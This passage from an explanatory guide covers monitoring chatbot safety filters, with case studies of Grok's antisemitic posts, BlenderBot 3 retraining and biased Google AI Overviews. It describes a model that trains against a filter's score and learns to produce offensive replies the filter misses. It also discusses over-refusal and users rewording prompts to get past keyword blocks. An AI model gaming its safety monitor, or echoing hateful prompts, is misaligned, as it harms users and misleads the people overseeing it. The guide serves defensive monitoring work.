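| Apply stricter limits for children or for one customer | Filter, over a reward that suits the most permissive audience | A filter can tighten what the model learned but can't loosen it |
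| Keep graphic sexual text out of a general product | Both | Some recent models still fail here, and an adult product can switch the filter off |
| Stop threats and calls for violence against a group | Both, with a strict filter | One miss can outweigh hundreds of needless blocks |
| Stop an agent from posting abuse | Both, with the filter on the tool call | The post can wait for a slower and more accurate check |
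| Any rule for a model that others will download | Reward | Users can leave out a filter, although they can also retrain the model |

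## Monitoring the deployed system and finding which layer failed

After release, failure rates can change even if nobody changes the tuned model or the filter, because users start sending different messages or the text around those messages changes. The developer needs a routine that detects when more offensive replies are reaching users, and records detailed enough to trace each reply to the layer that failed.

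### Trying a new filter silently

A new filter should first run without blocking anything, as Anthropic's weapons filter did in its month-long shadow deployment. The product sends every reply to both the old filter and the new one but acts only on the old one's verdicts, so users aren't affected if the new filter's threshold is badly wrong.

When comparing an old filter with a new one, reviewers learn most from the replies that only one of them flags. In a hypothetical trial of a million replies, the old filter flags 1,200 and the new one flags 900. Both flag 500 of the same replies, so 700 are flagged only by the old filter and 400 only by the new one. Reviewers read 100 replies from each of these two groups and find 10 offensive replies in the first sample and 40 in the second. Scaled up, switching to the new filter would lose about 70 correct blocks and gain 160, while removing 630 needless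 blocks and adding 240. Reading 200 replies is enough to suggest that the new filter catches more offensive replies and blocks fewer harmless ones.

The comparison can't count the replies that both filters miss. A silent trial also doesn't show how people respond to being blocked, and some will reword a message until it gets through. The developer should therefore switch the new filter on for perhaps 1% of users before giving it to everyone.

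### What to sample and what to count

Once the filter is live, reviewers should regularly read samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. They can estimate the filter's precision from the flagged sample. Offensive replies are rare among the unflagged ones, so it helps to run a slower, more accurate filter over those overnight and have people read whatever it flags. Reviewers still need to read a small random sample of the unflagged replies, because the slower filter also misses some kinds of offensive text.

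The flag rate is easy to track but hard to interpret. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. A small group of people recruited through adverts had tried it before the launch, and they triggered the safety classifier much less often than the public did later. After press coverage of the chatbot, many users wanted to talk about Facebook, Meta's chief executive and divisive politics. Someone looking only at the flag rate might have concluded that the chatbot had got worse.

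A fixed daily test helps to show why the filter is flagging more replies. The developer sends the same few hundred saved replies to the filter and the same few hundred prompts to the model. If the verdicts on the saved replies change, the filter has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it. If those verdicts stay the same but the filter flags more of the model's new replies, the model or its instructions have changed. If neither test result changes but flags rise in live use, the cause is probably a change in what users are sending.

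Appeals from blocked users help to find false positives, and user reports help to find misses, though users report very few of the misses. Paid reviewers judged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate, even though the bot had a filter. Users marked only 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, and the reviewers considered 46% of those marked messages good. Users therefore correctly reported at most about one inappropriate message in twenty.

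Xu and colleagues defined hostile conversations as those where the classifier flagged more than 5% of messages. The reviewers found 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in these conversations, about four times the 0.59% in ordinary ones. Yet users marked messages as inappropriate at almost the same rate in both (0.104% and 0.099%). Someone trying to provoke an insult has little reason to complain about getting one, so the failure rate can rise without a rise in complaints.

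The developer should rerun all the release tests after any change to the model, the system prompt, the filter, the code that assembles the prompt, or any search tool whose results go into the prompt.

### What privacy rules keep from reviewers

Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from reading the conversations, as they did in the replay of Microsoft's production traffic. A team under such rules may still be able to keep scores, categories, counts and version numbers. With these it can notice a change, but it can't tell whether a flagged reply contained an insult or a quotation.

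Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States who accepted terms that allowed the release of selected conversations for research. In the terms, Meta told users to leave out personal information, and users could withhold a conversation by ticking a box. Software removed identifying details before anyone reviewed the text.

When users choose which conversations to share, they may be most likely to withhold the ugliest ones, which would make the product look safer than it is. Removing names also makes harassment harder to judge, because the reviewer may not be able to tell whether an insult is aimed at a classmate or a character in a story. To help fill these gaps, a team can pay testers to write conversations resembling the ones its logs point to, and ask people who file an appeal for permission to read the exchange.

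### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It replies publicly to users who tag it on X, the social network Musk also owns. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) documents what Grok posted on July 8, 2025. Grok claimed that people with surnames like "Steinberg" keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Hitler, and it went on to describe camps as an effective method. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), sixteen members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

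xAI published its explanation at the end of that week, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some code "upstream" of the bot, and the change added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, which would put the end at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so by its own account the instructions remained live for roughly three hours or more after staff knew something was wrong.

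To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, which involve removing parts of a system one at a time and checking whether the fault disappears. These pointed to three instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

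Much of this story comes only from xAI:

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Grok posted the antisemitic messages | Screenshots, and the Grok account's own acknowledgement |
| xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier | The instructions themselves, which xAI publishes |
| A code change restored old instructions for 16 hours | xAI's statement |
| Three of those instructions caused the posts | xAI's description of its own experiments |
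| The underlying model was not at fault | xAI's statement |
| xAI then acted to block hate speech before posting | xAI's statement, without details |

A competing explanation is the public change xAI made over the July 4 weekend, when it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found similar wording in the prompt that xAI published after the incident, with the condition that such claims have good empirical support, so xAI evidently didn't consider that line the main cause. Musk emphasized that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits the replies to leading questions, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes that some of the posts appeared without any clear prompting.

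#### Whether the model was at fault

xAI called the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible if it means only that nobody had retrained the model. It doesn't follow that the model was sound. The model wrote the posts, and whether a model that has been told to be blunt and match the tone of a thread goes on to praise Hitler depends on its training. xAI's ablations showed which instructions mattered for Grok. To clear the model, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to other models and find that they failed as badly.

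The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, later compared six leading models. Grok was the worst at recognising and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The test came out six months after the incident, when xAI had already replaced the model, so it can't show what went wrong in July.

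#### What "ban hate speech" meant

On the evening of July 8, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. The wording suggests an output filter, but xAI didn't specify what it had done and didn't answer when Czopek asked about its measures against hate speech. The Decoder observed at the time that Grok was either not responding or replying only with images, so xAI may have added a filter or a new instruction, or simply turned off text replies. It is also unclear from the statement whether Grok already had an output filter. If it did, that filter let through many posts that any reasonable policy would have blocked.

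The incident later affected Grok 4, the newer model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a July 15 post in which xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again. Within about a week, offensive text had come in through instructions, other people's posts and search results, and xAI did not report retraining the model in any of these cases.

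### Changes that bypass training

A new instruction can undo much of reward tuning's effect without changing the model's weights. A separate output filter still applies its own policy, provided that faulty code can't bypass it.

xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter it without review. If xAI's account of July is correct, the old instructions then arrived through a code change, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss. The members of Congress asked what had become of the promised checks.

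It is safer to check the text that the model receives, after the code has assembled it. The product can compute a short fingerprint of the fixed instructions in each request and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the two differ, the product falls back on the last approved prompt and alerts someone. Releasing each change to a small share of traffic first, with an automatic way to undo it, would limit the damage from anything the check misses. A counter for repeated phrases should also set off an alarm when a trope appears 100 times in an hour, even if the filter passes each post individually.

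To trace an offensive reply, the developer needs the complete prompt, the versions of the model and filter, and the filter's score at the time. The developer first runs the saved reply through the same filter again. If it scores above the threshold, the filter can detect the text, so the product must have skipped the check or ignored the result. If it scores below the threshold, the filter missed it.

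Either way the model wrote the reply, so the next step is to find out what changed there. The developer generates many replies with each combination of old and new model and old and new prompt. These are invented results, in offensive replies per 10,000:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 90 |
| New model | 3 | 95 |

The new prompt causes nearly all the damage here, and reverting it is the quickest fix. If only the bottom row had jumped, the new model would be the likely cause. If only the bottom-right figure were high, the two changes would be harmful only in combination, and testing each one separately would have missed the problem.

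### Incidents in 2026

Grok caused another scandal in March 2026, when users asked it for "vulgar" comments about rival football clubs, a trend described in Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them, and Manchester United reported vulgar posts about the 1958 Munich air crash. No faulty update is needed to explain these posts, since users asked for abuse, the model complied, and nothing stopped the result from being published.

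It is unclear what xAI changed afterwards. According to Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026), X was said to be investigating, but neither X nor xAI immediately answered questions. Sky Sports noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were getting no reply, which it took as a possible sign that Grok no longer responded to certain terms. If xAI did block certain terms, a user might get round the block by asking for "crude" comments instead, whereas a check on the finished post would be harder to evade.

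The August 2026 incident involved AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results, but the same failure could happen in a chat product. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched for "I'm alone with an African" and got advice about locking the door and calling the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The same search about a Brit suggested offering tea and talking about the weather, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). Google said that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements, which it didn't describe. A week after the first article, Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reported that people had been finding similar contrasts since August 23.

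Output filters are poorly suited to catching a model that answers differently depending on which group a question names, because each answer can look harmless by itself. For example, advice to call the police if you feel unsafe is offensive only if the model answers the same question about another nationality with a suggestion about tea. The developer has to test for this failure with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, then compare the answers.

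One search per group isn't enough to find out which groups get harmful answers. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the harmful answer about Muslims but not for Christians or Hindus, while other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra, who researches search systems, thinks the results almost certainly vary with the user, place and time, and may also be partly random. So a developer who can't reproduce a complaint on the first try shouldn't close it.

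Google gave a more specific explanation for a smaller error in February, when it sent out a news alert containing the N-word. The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word* quotes the company as saying that no AI was involved. Google said a system had recognised a euphemism for the slur on several web pages and put the slur itself into the alert, and its safety filters "did not properly trigger". Google withdrew the alert and said it was working to prevent a repeat. Checking the finished text against a word list would have been enough to catch this error, which is rare.

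### Retraining on flagged conversations

Flags and complaints are also training data. Xu and colleagues describe in detail how Meta used conversations with BlenderBot 3 to update both the filter and the model. BlenderBot 3 predates ChatGPT, so its failure rates are only of historical interest.

The filter was a safety classifier that replaced unsafe replies with a stock message. The researchers retrained it on live conversations that reviewers had labeled. Its F1 score on those conversations rose from 51.4 to 98.4, while its scores on three of four public test sets changed by less than half a point. Its score fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the fourth, a set of messages that people wrote to fool a classifier.

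The old classifier scored low partly because it had been running during those conversations, so every offensive reply left in the data was one it had missed. The new score shows that a classifier can learn from the replies an earlier one missed, but the next model's failures may be different. The drop on the fourth set is a reason to keep running the old tests after an update.

Ratings from the public needed cleaning because some users deliberately approve of bad replies. The researchers removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model trained on everyone else's. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings was 82.0% accurate, up from 80.7% without the removal. Training on paid reviewers' labels instead gave 88.8%.

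To make the chatbot itself safer, they tried several kinds of training on a 3-billion-parameter version. Every row after the second in this table shows the general feedback training with something added. They used the reward model to identify good replies and the updated safety classifier to identify safe ones.

| Training | Good replies | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
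| Original chatbot | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| General feedback | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Penalty for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies, penalised where they aren't needed | 90.4% | 99.6% |

General feedback made the chatbot better to talk to but no safer, even though the reward model's training data included safety examples. The researchers suspected this was because the reward model's score measured many things besides safety.

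The penalty lowered the probability of each word in an unsafe reply relative to another word the model considered likely. When trained with the penalty alone, the model often wrote incoherent messages, apparently because it had learned only what to avoid.

Teaching a single stock reply, such as an offer to change the subject, solved the safety problem but made the chatbot much worse, because it began using the reply in harmless conversations too. Mentioning the user's topic in the stock reply helped. The last version was also trained on examples of harmless conversations in which the stock reply was wrong, which brought its quality back to that of the version trained on general feedback. Rule-based rewards counter over-refusal in the same way.

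Meta then trained a version with 175 billion parameters on the general feedback, using the updated classifier to help label the examples. In human reviews, the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4% after three rounds. Those reviews covered only conversations that had been safe up to that point, so they don't show how the large model would have responded to abusive users.

### When the filter's score becomes the reward

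The classifier that produced the safety figures in the table also picked out the unsafe examples used in training. A score of 99.6% therefore shows that the chatbot learned to write replies that this classifier labels safe, but some of those replies could still be offensive.

Training against any automatic score tends to expose what the score leaves out. After the first round on the large chatbot, the researchers noticed that their reward model overlooked repeated phrases and absent punctuation, so they added hand-written rules to catch them. An insinuation that the filter can't recognise is much harder to spot than these obvious faults, and users may enjoy it.

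The earlier example of a filter used as a grader assumed that training doesn't change how often the model gives offensive replies that the filter misses. Training can make these replies more common if it also rewards helpfulness. For example, 10,000 replies to requests for bigoted jokes might include 1,000 offensive jokes that the filter recognises and 100 that it misses. The other 8,900 are refusals or harmless jokes, which get a reward of 0. An offensive joke gets 1 point for being what the user asked for and loses 6 if the filter flags it.

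With β = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of each kind of reply by exp(reward). The missed jokes gain a factor of about 2.7, while the recognised ones shrink to 0.7% of their former weight. Scaled back to 10,000 replies, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 8,900 | 9,697 |
| Offensive replies the filter stops | 1,000 | 7 |
| Offensive replies users see | 100 | 296 |
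| Filter's recall | 91% | 2% |

The model writes far fewer offensive replies in total, and the filter's flags almost disappear. This looks like an improvement on a dashboard, but users see three times as many offensive jokes as before. The fall in flags would have been good news if the filter had stayed independent of the training.

The remedy is a second, *held-out* filter that isn't used in the reward or to choose training examples. It should run on the replies that the production filter passes. If it catches half of the missed jokes, it flags 50 before training and 148 afterwards, which reveals the problem. It works only if it can catch what the first filter misses, so it should be trained on different data and preferably have a different design.

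Alibaba took this kind of precaution when it trained a model against Qwen3Guard and measured the result with a different filter, WildGuard. The gain on WildGuard suggests that training against a filter can bring real improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures Qwen3Guard would catch.

A held-out filter also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between training runs, because the choice gradually favours runs whose failures the filter misses. People should therefore label a fresh sample of replies to hostile prompts before each release, and their labels should decide whether the new model replaces the old one. The missed failures they find can be added to the production filter's next training set.

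### From symptom to repair

A fix that works in one language can leave the same fault in another. In November 2025, four months after xAI's apology, PBS published an Associated Press report that France's government was taking action over French-language Grok posts questioning the use of gas chambers. The ADL found that the most widely used chatbots all rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. Filters are also weaker in some languages and dialects, so the developer has to test each layer separately in every language it supports.

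The table starts from what a monitoring team is likely to notice first. The "fixed tests" are the saved replies and prompts that the developer runs every day.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rise, and the fixed tests don't change | Users are sending different messages, perhaps after press coverage | Read a sample of the flagged conversations | Add the new kinds of message to the tests, and adjust the threshold only if precision has changed |
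| Flags rise, and the model's replies to the fixed prompts get worse | A change to the model, its prompt or the code that assembles the prompt | Test old and new versions in every combination | Undo the change, then correct and retest it |
| Flags rise, and verdicts on the saved replies change | A new filter version or threshold | Compare versions and scores | Restore the old settings, or recalibrate |
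| Flags fall while complaints rise | The filter is down, or training has taught the model to get past it | Look for skipped checks, then run the held-out filter on passed replies and have people label a sample | Restore the filter, or retrain it on its misses and take its score out of the reward |
| The filter blocks harmless replies | The threshold is too low, or the filter lacks context | Read appeals and flagged replies by category | Raise the threshold, give the filter the user's message, or add exceptions to its policy |
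| The model declines harmless requests | The reward favours refusing | Run harmless prompts with the filter off | Penalise needless refusals at the next training run |
| Failures cluster in one language | One or both layers had too few examples in it | Have native speakers write tests, and run each layer on them separately | Add labelled examples to the weaker layer, with human review of reported replies until it improves |
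| Answers differ by the group a user mentions | The model has learned a stereotype, and no single reply breaks a rule | Compare many answers to prompts that differ only in the group | Correct the prompt or retrain the model, since a filter that reads one reply at a time can't detect the difference |
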